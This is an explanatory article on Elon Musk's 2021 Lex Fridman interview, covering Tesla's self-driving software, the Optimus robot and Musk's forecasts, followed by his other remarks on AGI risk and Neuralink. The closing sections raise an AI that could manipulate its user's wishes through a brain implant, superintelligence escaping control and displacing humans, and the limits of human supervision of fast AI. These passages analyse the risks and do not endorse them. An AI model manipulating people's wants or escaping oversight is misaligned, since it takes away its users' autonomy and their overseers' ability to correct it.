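# Elon Musk's December 2021 interview with Lex Fridman on robots, AI and the future of civilization

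## What the interview covers and what it leaves out

On 28 December 2021, the American computer scientist Lex Fridman published episode 252 of his podcast, a conversation of about two and a half hours with Elon Musk. They talked about rockets, a city on Mars, Tesla's self-driving software and its planned humanoid robot, money, history, memes and love. Musk gave dates for a driverless Tesla, a robot prototype and the first human landing on Mars. The episode does not cover Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, or the danger of artificial general intelligence, though people sometimes cite it on both subjects.

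The episode's official page, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, lists Musk as chief executive of SpaceX (rockets), Tesla (electric cars), Neuralink and the Boring Company (tunnels). Newshub's *Elon Musk says humans will be on Mars* (2021), a report on the interview published two days later, describes him as the world's richest man. He had also cofounded the AI laboratory OpenAI, but he didn't begin building its competitor xAI until 2023, according to Hinchliffe's *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (2026). At the end of 2021, most of the AI he controlled was Tesla's, and that is the AI he talks about in the interview.

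Fridman started the podcast in 2018 as the *Artificial Intelligence Podcast* and renamed it after himself in 2020. A good part of his audience came through Musk. In 2019 Musk praised a study Fridman had done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that drivers stayed attentive while using Tesla's Autopilot. Fridman then interviewed him at Tesla's offices. The study had not been peer-reviewed, and Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road-safety regulator, called it "deeply flawed". They recorded a second episode later in 2019. The 2021 interview was their third, and two more followed in 2023 and 2024. The 2021 interview is friendly throughout. Fridman opens by thanking Musk for giving the world hope, and when he asks for dates, he doesn't mention the earlier ones Musk had missed.

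The interview seems to take place in Austin, Texas, since Fridman speaks of people's dogs "here in Austin". Musk and Fridman also mention that version 10.6 of Tesla's driving software has just come out, which dates the recording to late 2021. "Next year" in Musk's forecasts therefore means 2022.

The official chapter times, which belong to the audio version of about 159 minutes, give the proportions:

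| Subject | Minutes (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Introduction and greetings | 8 |
| Rockets and Mars, with a digression on wormholes | 38 |
| How Musk reasons | 10 |
| Money and cryptocurrency | 14 |
| Tesla's driving software | 34 |
| Tesla Bot, the humanoid robot | 11 |
| History, Russia and Vladimir Putin | 14 |
| Reviewing memes | 14 |
| Comedy, cartoons, advice, love, the meaning of life | 16 |

Tesla's AI and its robot together take about 44 minutes, a little over a quarter. The robot alone gets less time than the memes.

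Press coverage focused mostly on Mars and bitcoin. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will land humans on Mars in 10 years* (2021), The Independent's *Elon Musk says humans landing on Mars in 10 years* and a report in the Washington Examiner all led with Musk's answer that the landing would take ten years at worst. Business Insider reported that he paused for 20 seconds before answering. Futurism's *Bitcoin Begetter* and Republic World's *Elon Musk denies being Satoshi Nakamoto* covered Musk's guess that the cryptographer Nick Szabo contributed more than anyone else to the ideas behind bitcoin. The YouTube upload, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2021), has more than 10 million views.

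### No Neuralink, and no warning about AGI

The AI in the Tesla chapters is of a particular kind. Musk is talking about neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of the pixels in an image, multiplies each number by a stored weight, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function f to the next layer:

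y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. Training means showing the network many examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time until its outputs come close to the right answers. Mathematicians call the multiply-and-add step a dot product, and Musk estimates dot products make up about 99% of the computing in a neural network. A network trained to find lane lines and pedestrians can do little else.

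Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "Digital superintelligence" is Musk's usual term for AI that outthinks humans in every way. He has warned about both on other occasions, and in 2019 he presented Neuralink as a response to them. The company makes a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading the brain's signals, and may also send signals back.

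Neuralink does not come up in the 2021 episode, although one of its managers was there. Shortly before the questions about Mars, Fridman mentions that Shivon Zilis is in the room, in case listeners hear another voice. According to Fortune (2025), Zilis was Neuralink's director of operations and special projects and had spent nearly eight years at the company by March 2025, so she already worked there in 2021. Hinchliffe notes that she also sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. Neither man asks her about either organisation.

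Musk also leaves AI out of his list of things that could end civilization, where one would most expect a warning about it. He names an external disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, something humans do to themselves, population collapse, a third world war and, in the very long run, the expanding Sun. He comes closest to discussing AGI in two places. He jokes about a toaster too intelligent for its job, which leads to a short exchange on whether a superintelligent robot would be depressed. Then, in his last long answer, he includes "silicon consciousness" among the kinds of consciousness he would like to see spread. He is cheerful about what robots will do to people's jobs and expects work to become optional.

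Fridman did not ask Musk about AI risk, and Musk did not raise it, but that is not evidence that he had stopped worrying about it. The mix-up about the episode's contents is easy to understand because the official page introduces Musk as head of Neuralink, the title ends with "AI", and he discussed these subjects with Fridman in other years. Podbean lists the 2024 conversation as "Neuralink and the Future of Humanity", and the 2023 one has a chapter on AI regulation.

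The full transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, also titled *Elon Musk*, is machine-made and incomplete, so a remark's absence from it doesn't prove that nobody said it. Andrej Karpathy, who was Tesla's director of AI at the time of the interview and whom both men praise in it, later ran the podcast's audio through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, as his *Lexicap* explains. The transcript has no speaker labels. A remark that nuclear weapons and pandemics should motivate people to settle Mars, for example, is probably Fridman's, judging only by the sense of the passage. Zilis appears as "Siobhan Ziles". The question about landing on Mars appears twice, and part of Musk's answer, which Mediaite quoted as "It's fundamentally engineering the vehicle", is missing. *Lex Fridman #252 (2021)*, a page on the fan site Musk Wiki, records that a search in May 2026 found no official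 transcript. The 2023 conversation does have one, made by people and with the speakers marked.

Anyone quoting Musk's exact words should therefore check them against the video. There is little risk that transcription errors hid a whole subject. Whisper could lose a sentence that mentions Neuralink, but it is unlikely to lose a whole discussion of it, and the official chapter list leaves no room for one. Musk Wiki's long summary, which was based on YouTube's own captions instead, has nothing on Neuralink or AGI either.

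### Reasoning from physics

The ten minutes on how Musk thinks help explain the rest of the interview, because he uses the same method on rockets, robots and money. He starts from physics, which he calls the law, and treats everything else as a recommendation. He first checks whether a technology would violate a law such as the conservation of energy or momentum. If it wouldn't, he reduces the problem to the statements he is most confident are true, reasons up from them as axioms, and checks his conclusion against them. He calls this first-principles analysis.

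Musk prefers to imagine the perfect arrangement of atoms first and then work out how to get the atoms into that shape. Designers who start with the tools and parts they know, he says, end up with whatever those tools can make. He concedes that nobody knows what the perfect product is and that their idea of it changes as they learn, so he recommends working from both the ideal product and the available tools.

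Musk also thinks "in the limit", which means imagining one quantity as very large or very small and seeing what changes. Rocket engineers often tell him that a part is expensive because they make so few. He then imagines making a million a year. If the part would still be expensive, low volume is not the reason, and the design has to change. He applies the same method to money. A trillion dollars would be useless to someone stranded alone on an island, so he concludes that money has no power of its own and is only a database for allocating resources.

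### The least a robot could cost

Applied to manufacturing, thinking in the limit gives a lower bound on cost. Take a machine, list the materials in it, multiply the mass m of each by its price per kilogram p, and add up:

lowest possible cost = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ

Musk imagines a magic wand that rearranges the atoms in a pile of raw materials into a machine for free. The machine would cost only as much as its materials, and nobody could build it for less without changing them. He then makes the stronger claim that a company that is really good at manufacturing can make anything in high volume at a cost that approaches the cost of the materials plus any licence fees for intellectual property.

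Fridman connected this with the robot. He had worked around humanoid robots in universities, where they were very expensive, and Jim Keller, an engineer who had worked for Musk at Tesla, had persuaded him that a Tesla Bot might be cheap. Neither Fridman nor Musk gives figures, but the calculation is easy. When Musk presented the robot in August 2021, he gave its weight as 125 pounds (56.7 kilograms), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022). The proportions of materials and the prices below are illustrative guesses, not Tesla's numbers.

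| Material | Mass (kg) | Price per kg | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 25.0 | $3 | $75 |
| Steel | 12.0 | $1 | $12 |
| Plastics | 8.0 | $2 | $16 |
| Copper | 6.0 | $10 | $60 |
| Battery materials | 5.0 | $15 | $75 |
| Magnets | 0.7 | $70 | $49 |
| Total | 56.7 | | $287 |

Doubling every price still leaves the total under $600, so the result does not depend much on the guesses. The materials in a humanoid robot cost hundreds of dollars. If a laboratory pays $100,000 for one, nearly all of that money goes to things other than materials, and no law of physics prevents engineers from reducing those other costs.

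This is a good reason to look for savings but a poor basis for predicting a price, because the cost floor leaves out the work of production. Musk himself says that bringing an advanced product into volume production is orders of magnitude harder than designing it. He said most of his time on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, went to producing the engines rather than designing them. Two robots made of the same materials have the same cost floor, even if one is simple to assemble and the other needs a thousand delicate steps.

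Computer chips are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, that the cost of anything made in volume approaches a floor set by its raw materials. Fortune (2021) reported when the robot was announced that it would use the same chips as Tesla's cars. Manufacturers have made chips in enormous numbers for decades, yet an advanced processor still costs thousands of times as much as the raw silicon in it, because the expense is in the factory and the patterning. If the cost is still approaching the floor, only very slowly, then the claim is compatible with almost any price in any given year. The floor also depends on what counts as raw. Battery-grade lithium compounds are already heavily refined, so a floor based on their cost would be higher than one based on the cost of ore.

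Musk's later experience with the robot supports this. When he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, host Dwarkesh Patel mentioned Chinese humanoids selling for about $6,000 and $13,000. Those prices are roughly 21 and 45 times the illustrative floor, and Musk described the robots as smaller and less capable than Tesla's, which he expected to cost more. He also said that Tesla had designed its robot's motors, gears, electronics and sensors from first principles, that no supply chain for them existed, and that output would therefore start "agonizingly slow". The method he recommended in 2021 thus has a drawback, because an engineer who rejects catalogue parts has to find or set up a manufacturer for the new ones.

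Musk is most careful about timing when he discusses Starship. He says that the physics "pencils out" and that success is one possible outcome, but that he doesn't know how long it will take. For self-driving, he names a year, which he estimates by extrapolating from the falling rate at which drivers had to take over from the software.

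## From self-driving cars to humanoid robots

The software behind that forecast is FSD (Full Self-Driving), which in 2021 could steer, brake and follow a route but needed a driver to watch it at all times. Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had expected self-driving to be very hard, but it was even harder. Because the road system was built for human drivers, who use eyes and a brain, he says "the only way" is to copy them with cameras and neural networks.

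### From light to a map of objects

The system starts with eight cameras. Each camera's sensor counts the photons, or particles of light, that strike each pixel. Most cameras then turn these counts into a picture that looks good to people, but Tesla was planning to skip that step. The raw counts preserve tiny differences between dark spots, which helps at night. Musk estimated that the processing takes about 1.6 milliseconds per camera, so skipping it for all eight would save about 13 milliseconds. But Tesla had trained its networks on processed pictures, so it would have to retrain them.

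The networks label each pixel, for example as "probably car" or "probably lane line". Musk calls the result a "giant bag of points". Code that Tesla's programmers wrote by hand in C and C++ then groups the points into objects. This produces a compact map of the objects around the car, with their positions and motions, which Musk calls a vector space. A few numbers can record a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving left at 3 metres per second, while video of that cyclist takes millions.

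Musk thought the hand-written code was close to a "local maximum", where further small changes no longer help although a different design might. For version 11, Tesla planned to add another layer of networks that would turn the points into objects, replacing a lot of C++ code. It also wanted all its networks to use surround video, the combined footage from every camera. The earliest networks had used single frames from one camera. A person needs several hours to label one clip of surround video, so Tesla had computers guess the labels first and people correct them. Musk said this raised productivity a hundredfold or more.

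A self-driving car's software has to keep track of objects that its cameras can no longer see. Musk gives the example of children who are about to cross the road when a truck blocks the view of them. The software has to keep the children in its map and predict where they will be when the car arrives. It can't store everything for long, because computer memory is limited and old positions become outdated. But if it deleted everything after five seconds, it would lose track of pedestrians who wait a minute behind an obstacle for the light to change. Musk therefore wants the networks to have memory across space as well as time.

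Delays matter too. In Musk's example, 150 milliseconds pass between light reaching the camera and a measurable change in the car's acceleration. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers this distance in that time:

30 m/s × 0.150 s = 4.5 m

If the delay never varies, the software can add 4.5 metres to its estimate of the car's position. Musk then supposes a further random delay of 0 to 100 milliseconds, which engineers call jitter. The car now travels between 4.5 and 7.5 metres before it responds, and the software cannot determine where in that 3-metre range it will be. Correcting for the middle of the range still leaves an error of up to 1.5 metres. One cause of jitter was controllers that updated only ten times a second. Tesla wanted a hundred updates a second, which would cut the controllers' maximum delay from 100 milliseconds to 10.

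Musk said that once the vector space is accurate, controlling the car is similar to controlling one in a video game such as *Grand Theft Auto*, though he didn't call it trivial. When Fridman brought up four-way stops, where each driver's move affects what the others do, Musk replied that such puzzles were not the hard part.

The comparison makes driving sound easier than it is. A game's program contains every character's exact position and the rules that determine what each will do next, but a perfect map of a junction doesn't include the intentions of a driver creeping forward. Musk's own example depends on guessing intentions, since the children behind the truck might stop. Tesla later moved away from hand-written control code as well. In version 12, which reached customers in 2024, a neural network trained on human driving replaced most of it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026,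 Musk described the whole system as compressing 1.5 gigabytes of video every second into 2 kilobytes of driving commands.

### Are cameras the only way?

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, uses cameras, radar and lidar. A lidar unit sends out laser pulses and times their return. If a pulse takes time t to come back and c is the speed of light, the object is at distance

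d = ct / 2

Lidar measures distances that a camera-only system has to infer from images. Radar also measures distance, using radio waves that pass through fog.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the service provides more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Musk's claim is therefore false as he stated it. The weaker claim that cameras can be enough still stands, since people drive using their eyes. That doesn't settle whether cameras are the quickest or safest way to build a self-driving car, and Waymo did it first with more sensors.

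Musk is right that much of the difficulty of self-driving lies in interpretation, so extra sensors don't solve everything. Lidar can measure where a traffic cone is, but software still has to work out that the cone means the road is closed. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure.

### Level 4 "next year"

Fridman asked when Tesla would solve Level 4, driving automation that needs no human driver within defined areas or conditions. Musk answered that 2022 looked "quite likely". He based this on the falling rate of disengagements, or driver takeovers. He expected FSD's accident rate to fall below the average driver's within the year. Tesla would then have to convince regulators, and Musk wanted the risk of injury to be two or three times lower than with a human driver before anyone relied on the system.

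Even when disengagements fall rapidly, reaching an acceptable rate can take years. As an illustration, if drivers take over once every 10 miles and that rate halves every three months, they will take over once every 160 miles after a year. Reaching one takeover per million miles would take 16.6 halvings in total, or just over four years. Not every takeover prevents a crash, so the required distance between takeovers might be shorter, but someone watching such a curve could still misjudge by years when the cars will be ready.

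Tesla was years late. In January 2025 Musk promised unsupervised driving in Austin by June, according to Fortune (2025). Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) described the service that opened that June, with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each. By July 2026 Tesla's AI chief reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. On 3 September the company began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. By the end of that month, the company's driverless total had reached nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about two million miles, according to Su (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results.

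If these services count as Level 4, they arrived more than three years later than forecast. Private owners still do not have Level 4 driving. Su reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to the version Tesla calls FSD (Supervised). Tesla states in a footnote to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that a driver must actively supervise this version and that it does not make the car autonomous.

Two million miles are also too few to test Musk's safety standard. In the United States, police record roughly one injury crash for every two million miles that people drive. If a driverless fleet has r injury crashes per mile on average, its chance of completing N miles without one is

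P = e^(−rN)

If a fleet has r injury crashes per mile on average, the chance that it drives N miles without one falls to 5% when N is about 3/r. Half the human rate is one injury crash per four million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than that, Tesla would need about 12 million miles with no injury crashes. If there were any, it would need more miles.

The crash reports so far are not reassuring, but they are inconclusive. Tesla's AI chief spoke of "zero notable incidents", but that same month Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four further crash reports from Tesla to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One concerned a collision involving a remote operator, who controls the car from a distance. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted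 eight Cybercab crashes in about two months of service. That count can't be compared with human drivers' record without knowing the Cybercab's mileage and who was at fault.

Motorhead (2026), a newsletter writer openly hostile to Tesla's claims, makes a more detailed criticism in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, finding that crashes had grown faster than miles driven for both the robotaxis and supervised FSD. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which airbags went off rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 off the highway, and 160% to 536 on highways, though Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. Owners now use FSD more in cities, where driving is harder, but that can't explain the highway increase. Motorhead also counted five interventions by remote operators and questioned whether the robotaxis are Level 4.

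Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that NHTSA was evaluating the Cybercab within a day of its launch. The agency later sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, with answers due by 30 October. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more deadly US crashes in which one of Tesla's driving systems was reportedly switched on. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about such cases.

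### The argument for a Tesla robot

Musk's case for Tesla Bot, which the company now calls Optimus, takes the driving work as its starting point. It can be laid out like this:

1. A self-driving car is a robot on four wheels, and Tesla is solving the problem of getting it around the real world with neural networks.
2. The same "real-world AI", his term for AI that perceives and acts in physical surroundings, will work in a robot with arms and legs. So will Tesla's software for running large networks on one low-power computer.
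3. Tesla is very good at manufacturing and at designing electric motors and power electronics.
4. Tesla can therefore build a useful humanoid, once it has developed the special motors and sensors.

Even if the first and third premises are granted, the argument depends mostly on the second. Recognising a person or a doorway is useful to both a car and a robot, but a factory robot has to handle objects, while a car has to avoid touching them. A driver controls little more than steering, acceleration and braking. If each had ten settings, there would be 10³ possible combinations at any moment. A robot with 50 joints and ten settings for each would have 10⁵⁰.

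Dwarkesh Patel put this objection to Musk on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A robot with arms has dozens of degrees of freedom, or independent ways its parts can move. Tesla's customers have also supplied millions of hours of driving as training data, but the company can't collect robot data that way because nobody would use robots that don't work yet. Musk called this a good point and "an important limitation and difference from cars".

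Musk proposed an "Optimus Academy", in which at least 10,000 real robots, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, would practise tasks by trial and error. Millions of simulated robots would also practise, and Tesla would use the real ones to correct the simulation where it differed from reality.

Robot practice could make up for part of the missing data. Suppose that 20,000 robots practise for 20 hours a day and ten million cars each drive for one. The robots then produce 400,000 hours a day and the cars ten million, a ratio of 1 to 25 instead of the 1 to 500 suggested by fleet size. But the hours are not equally useful, because most of the driving shows a person doing the job properly, while much of the practice will show a robot failing at it. Tesla also has to pay for every practice robot and needs hands sturdy enough to survive the practice.

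In 2021 Musk named two difficulties in building humanoid robots, real-world AI and manufacturing. By February 2026 he had added the hand, which he called harder than all the other electromechanical parts combined. Patel's co-host John Collison remarked that self-driving took about ten years to get from impressive demonstrations to working services, and that nobody had yet shown an impressive robot hand. Musk replied that the robot would use the same chips as the car and "very much the same AI".

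Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, doubts that cameras can capture the information a robot needs to use its hands well. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that video of people at work records none of what they feel. He argued that speech and image recognition succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch. Practice with real robots partly answers his objection, but only if the robots' hands have sensors that capture the right information.

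Other developers have built models that can control humanoid robots without needing a fleet of customers' cars. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That failure rate is still high for a production line, and the company presented the work as a proof of concept. Even so, these results make Tesla's driving data look less decisive than Musk's argument requires. Musk himself plans to use a language model, xAI's Grok, to assign tasks to Tesla's robots.

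### What Optimus has done so far

Musk told Fridman that Tesla would "probably" have a decent prototype of its humanoid robot towards the end of 2022. On 30 September 2022, a prototype walked onto a stage without a tether, waved, and did the "raise the roof" dance move. Staff had to bring out a second, sleeker prototype because it could not yet walk. If walking and waving are enough to make a prototype decent, this was the interview's most successful AI forecast.

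Production took much longer. In January 2025 the target was several thousand robots that year, according to Fortune. A year later Musk said on an earnings call that Tesla's factories were not using Optimus in any material way. Tesla did not announce its first production-quality robots until its third-quarter update in October 2026, as Yi (2026) reported from China in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The update included no figures for output, orders or revenue.

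Tesla builds the robots at its Fremont factory in California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that most of a production line for a million robots a year is in place, and that Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier can delay production, a problem with custom parts that the cost-floor argument doesn't account for.

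The robot isn't finished either. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that Musk admitted Tesla still had work to do on the AI, mechanics and reliability, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but withstand constant use, and they can't heal as skin does. The academy was still a plan, now for 10,000 to 20,000 robots. Musk expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. He also claimed that no competitor was close, but Lambert considered the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics at least as far along. In early December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gave a similar date for large-scale production.

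### Dangerous jobs, companionship and optional work

In 2021 Musk wanted the robots to start with work that is dangerous, boring or likely to cause repetitive strain injuries. He said that even someone who likes washing dishes doesn't want to do it eight hours a day, every day. In October 2026 he still named dangerous and repetitive industrial jobs as the first uses, and also included work that has to continue around the clock.

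Fridman raised the idea of companionship, asking whether robots could reduce loneliness as dogs do. Musk admitted that he hadn't thought about it, but he quickly warmed to the idea. He suggested that each robot could develop its own personality to suit its owner, and that small imperfections would make it special. Fridman added that mistakes which are unacceptable on the road might be adorable at home. That may be true of misunderstanding a joke, but a 57-kilogram robot that falls over near a child could injure them.

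Musk told Fridman that "work will become optional" many years from now, and that society would have to pair the robots with "some kind of universal basic income", a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. He didn't elaborate on how that would work. Fridman also asked about hundreds of millions of robots, but Musk hadn't thought that far ahead.

He has since become much bolder. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* quoted him as calling Optimus potentially "the biggest product of all time". He said Optimus and self-driving could bring about a world without poverty in which everyone had access to an excellent surgeon. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he predicted that companies consisting only of AI and robots would far outperform any that kept people involved, and that this would happen very quickly. Yet he also expected Tesla to employ more people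 as its robots multiplied, because output would grow even faster. Both predictions can be true for a while, but Tesla can't keep adding people for long if companies without them do far better.

In *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, close to the whole federal budget at the time. He also compared basic income to the bread and circuses of ancient Rome, handouts that keep people quiet without giving them economic opportunity or political power. Robots that produced as much as Musk expects would make the payments affordable, but he has less of an answer to the second objection. Workers can strike because employers need them. In an economy that no longer needed their work, people would depend on whoever controlled or taxed the robots to keep paying them.

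## AGI risk and Neuralink in Musk's other interviews

Musk does not discuss AGI or Neuralink in the December 2021 episode, but he has talked about both at length in other interviews. The main one is his second interview with Fridman, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published in November 2019.

Fridman asked whether an AI would need consciousness to match or exceed human intelligence. Musk replied that people mix up several things under the word "intelligence", but he said AI would "unequivocally yes" be able to outthink people in every way. He also expected it to be self-aware and to simulate consciousness so well that nobody could tell the difference.

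Musk used the word "singularity" for the arrival of digital superintelligence because what happens afterwards is so hard to predict. He said the outcome could be good or bad, and that people should try to improve the odds of a good one.

Fridman offered three ways to escape harm: more work on AI safety, settling other planets, and merging with AI. Musk started with safety, saying that investors were putting tremendous sums into AI but too little into making it safe. He wanted a government agency to check AI for risks to the public, as other agencies do for food, drugs, cars and aircraft. He doubted that it would come in time, since governments usually create a regulator years after something terrible has happened. As an example, he said carmakers fought a requirement to fit seatbelts although people had known for a decade or more that the belts saved lives, and he guessed that hundreds of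 thousands died as a result.

Seatbelts support his point about delay, but they were an easier case. Car crashes are frequent and each one harms few people, so researchers could count the deaths and governments could correct their mistake. If a superintelligence got out of control, governments might not get a second chance to correct theirs. That is a good reason to set up the agency early, but it also means the agency would have to write its rules without accident statistics.

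### The argument for merging with AI

Musk's other answer was symbiosis, in which people join with AI through a brain-computer interface instead of competing with it. The argument has four premises:

1. People cannot be smarter than a digital superintelligence.
2. The brain already combines two very unequal parts. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, the older brain structures behind drives and emotions, yet it works to satisfy them.
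3. A brain-computer interface could add digital superintelligence as a third layer, which would coexist with the other two just as peacefully.
4. The interface has to arrive before superintelligence, or not long after it.

Musk concluded, "If you cannot beat them, join them." He said only that the plan's chance of success was "above zero percent." Joking about the film *Dumb and Dumber*, he suggested the odds might improve from one in a million to one in a thousand and eventually one in ten, depending on how fast Neuralink progressed. He also had a reason to build the implants regardless of superintelligence, since they could help people with spinal injuries or strokes.

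Even if the first premise is true, joining the machines may not keep people competitive. A person linked to an AI still has to take part in its decisions, and a rival AI could decide without a person. Musk's forecast that companies without people would outperform the rest counts against symbiosis for the same reason.

The second premise describes a relationship between parts of one animal. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together, share the same genes and die together. A cortex that ignored hunger would soon starve. Engineers train an AI separately, and it doesn't die when its user does, so the comparison gives no reason to expect an AI to serve its user as the cortex serves the limbic system. Musk had used a more worrying analogy with Axios in 2018, saying that humans pushed other primates into small habitats and zoos after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same could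 happen to people. An AI is separate from its users, as humans are from gorillas, so this analogy fits better in that respect.

In 2023 Fridman asked Musk whether greater intelligence brings greater control over violent instincts. Musk said it does, and compared humans with chimpanzees. That means a more intelligent layer of the brain, such as the cortex, can override an older one. People may be glad that the cortex restrains their violence, but they would have less reason to welcome a digital layer that restrained them whenever it judged their wishes primitive.

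A fast connection between a brain and an AI could leave either one in charge. Musk wanted the interface to both read neurons and trigger them, and he expected that triggering the right ones could change a person's mood. An AI with that power could change what its user wants, so the link might make people easier to control. Whether it did would depend on the AI's goals, which were the problem the interface was supposed to solve.

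### Is slow output the bottleneck?

Musk has also argued for Neuralink on the grounds that it would let people communicate faster. In 2018 he said "we have a bandwidth problem" because people cannot communicate fast enough through their fingers. He returned to this with Fridman in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought an AI able to communicate at terabits per second would get "bored" waiting for people, who manage a few bits per second, and that he compared it to "talking to a tree." According to *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the fan site Muskwiki, he estimated that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day.

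Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, agree that people are slow, but they put the limit in thinking itself. The two Caltech neuroscientists compare the range of actions a person could take in a given time and ignore differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. If someone chooses among N equally likely actions in t seconds, the information rate R is

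R = log₂(N) / t

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing among 1,024 possible actions every second therefore gives 10 bits per second.

For typing, Zheng and Meister start with an advanced typist who produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

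2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters, so the speed of their fingers can't be the only limit. Blindfolded speedcubing, in which a contestant studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking, provides a further test. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. Studying the cube takes much less movement than solving it, yet the rate is hardly higher than for typing. Zheng and Meister collected many such figures:

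| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

So ten bits per second is a rough order of magnitude, and the estimate depends on the method. If each character of speech carries one bit, as in the typing estimate, then 160 words a minute gives 13 bits per second, a third of the table's figure for speaking. But even the highest rates are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

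The finding is also compatible with Musk's estimate of less than one bit per second. Someone who communicates at 10 bits per second for two hours a day, and not at all otherwise, averages 10 × 2 / 24 = 0.83 bits per second. The low average comes mostly from the 22 hours without communication, so it isn't evidence that fingers are the bottleneck.

In a passage headed "The Musk illusion", Zheng and Meister suggest that people feel they think faster than they do because they could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second. It feels as though they could have them all at once, but the thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through an implant, so he could just use a telephone.

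Other researchers have questioned how much this number covers. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but says that including unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates. But an AI would learn little about a person's wishes from the signals that control walking. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the implant developer Paradromics, summarizes Zheng and Meister's evidence as a limit of less than 50 bits per second, which allows for the higher figures in the table.

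High-capacity implants can be useful even if thinking is slow. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues that a device may need to record a lot of neural data to decode accurately what someone is trying to say. Better recording can bring a paralysed person closer to normal communication speed. Exceeding that speed may be harder because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) argues, the person still has to work out what to communicate next, and that step may not speed up as much as the hardware.

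The strongest safety argument for a faster link between brains and computers is that it could help people supervise AI. According to Muskwiki, Musk thinks people can stay in the loop if they communicate fast enough. They could then give an AI more guidance and check more of its work, and an implant might even detect unease that they hadn't yet put into words. But the gap in speed is too large for this to help much. An AI producing a terabit per second would be about 22 billion times faster than a person reading at 45 bits per second. If an implant made the person read ten times faster, the AI would still be 2.2 billion times faster, and supervisors would still have to rely on summaries and spot checks.

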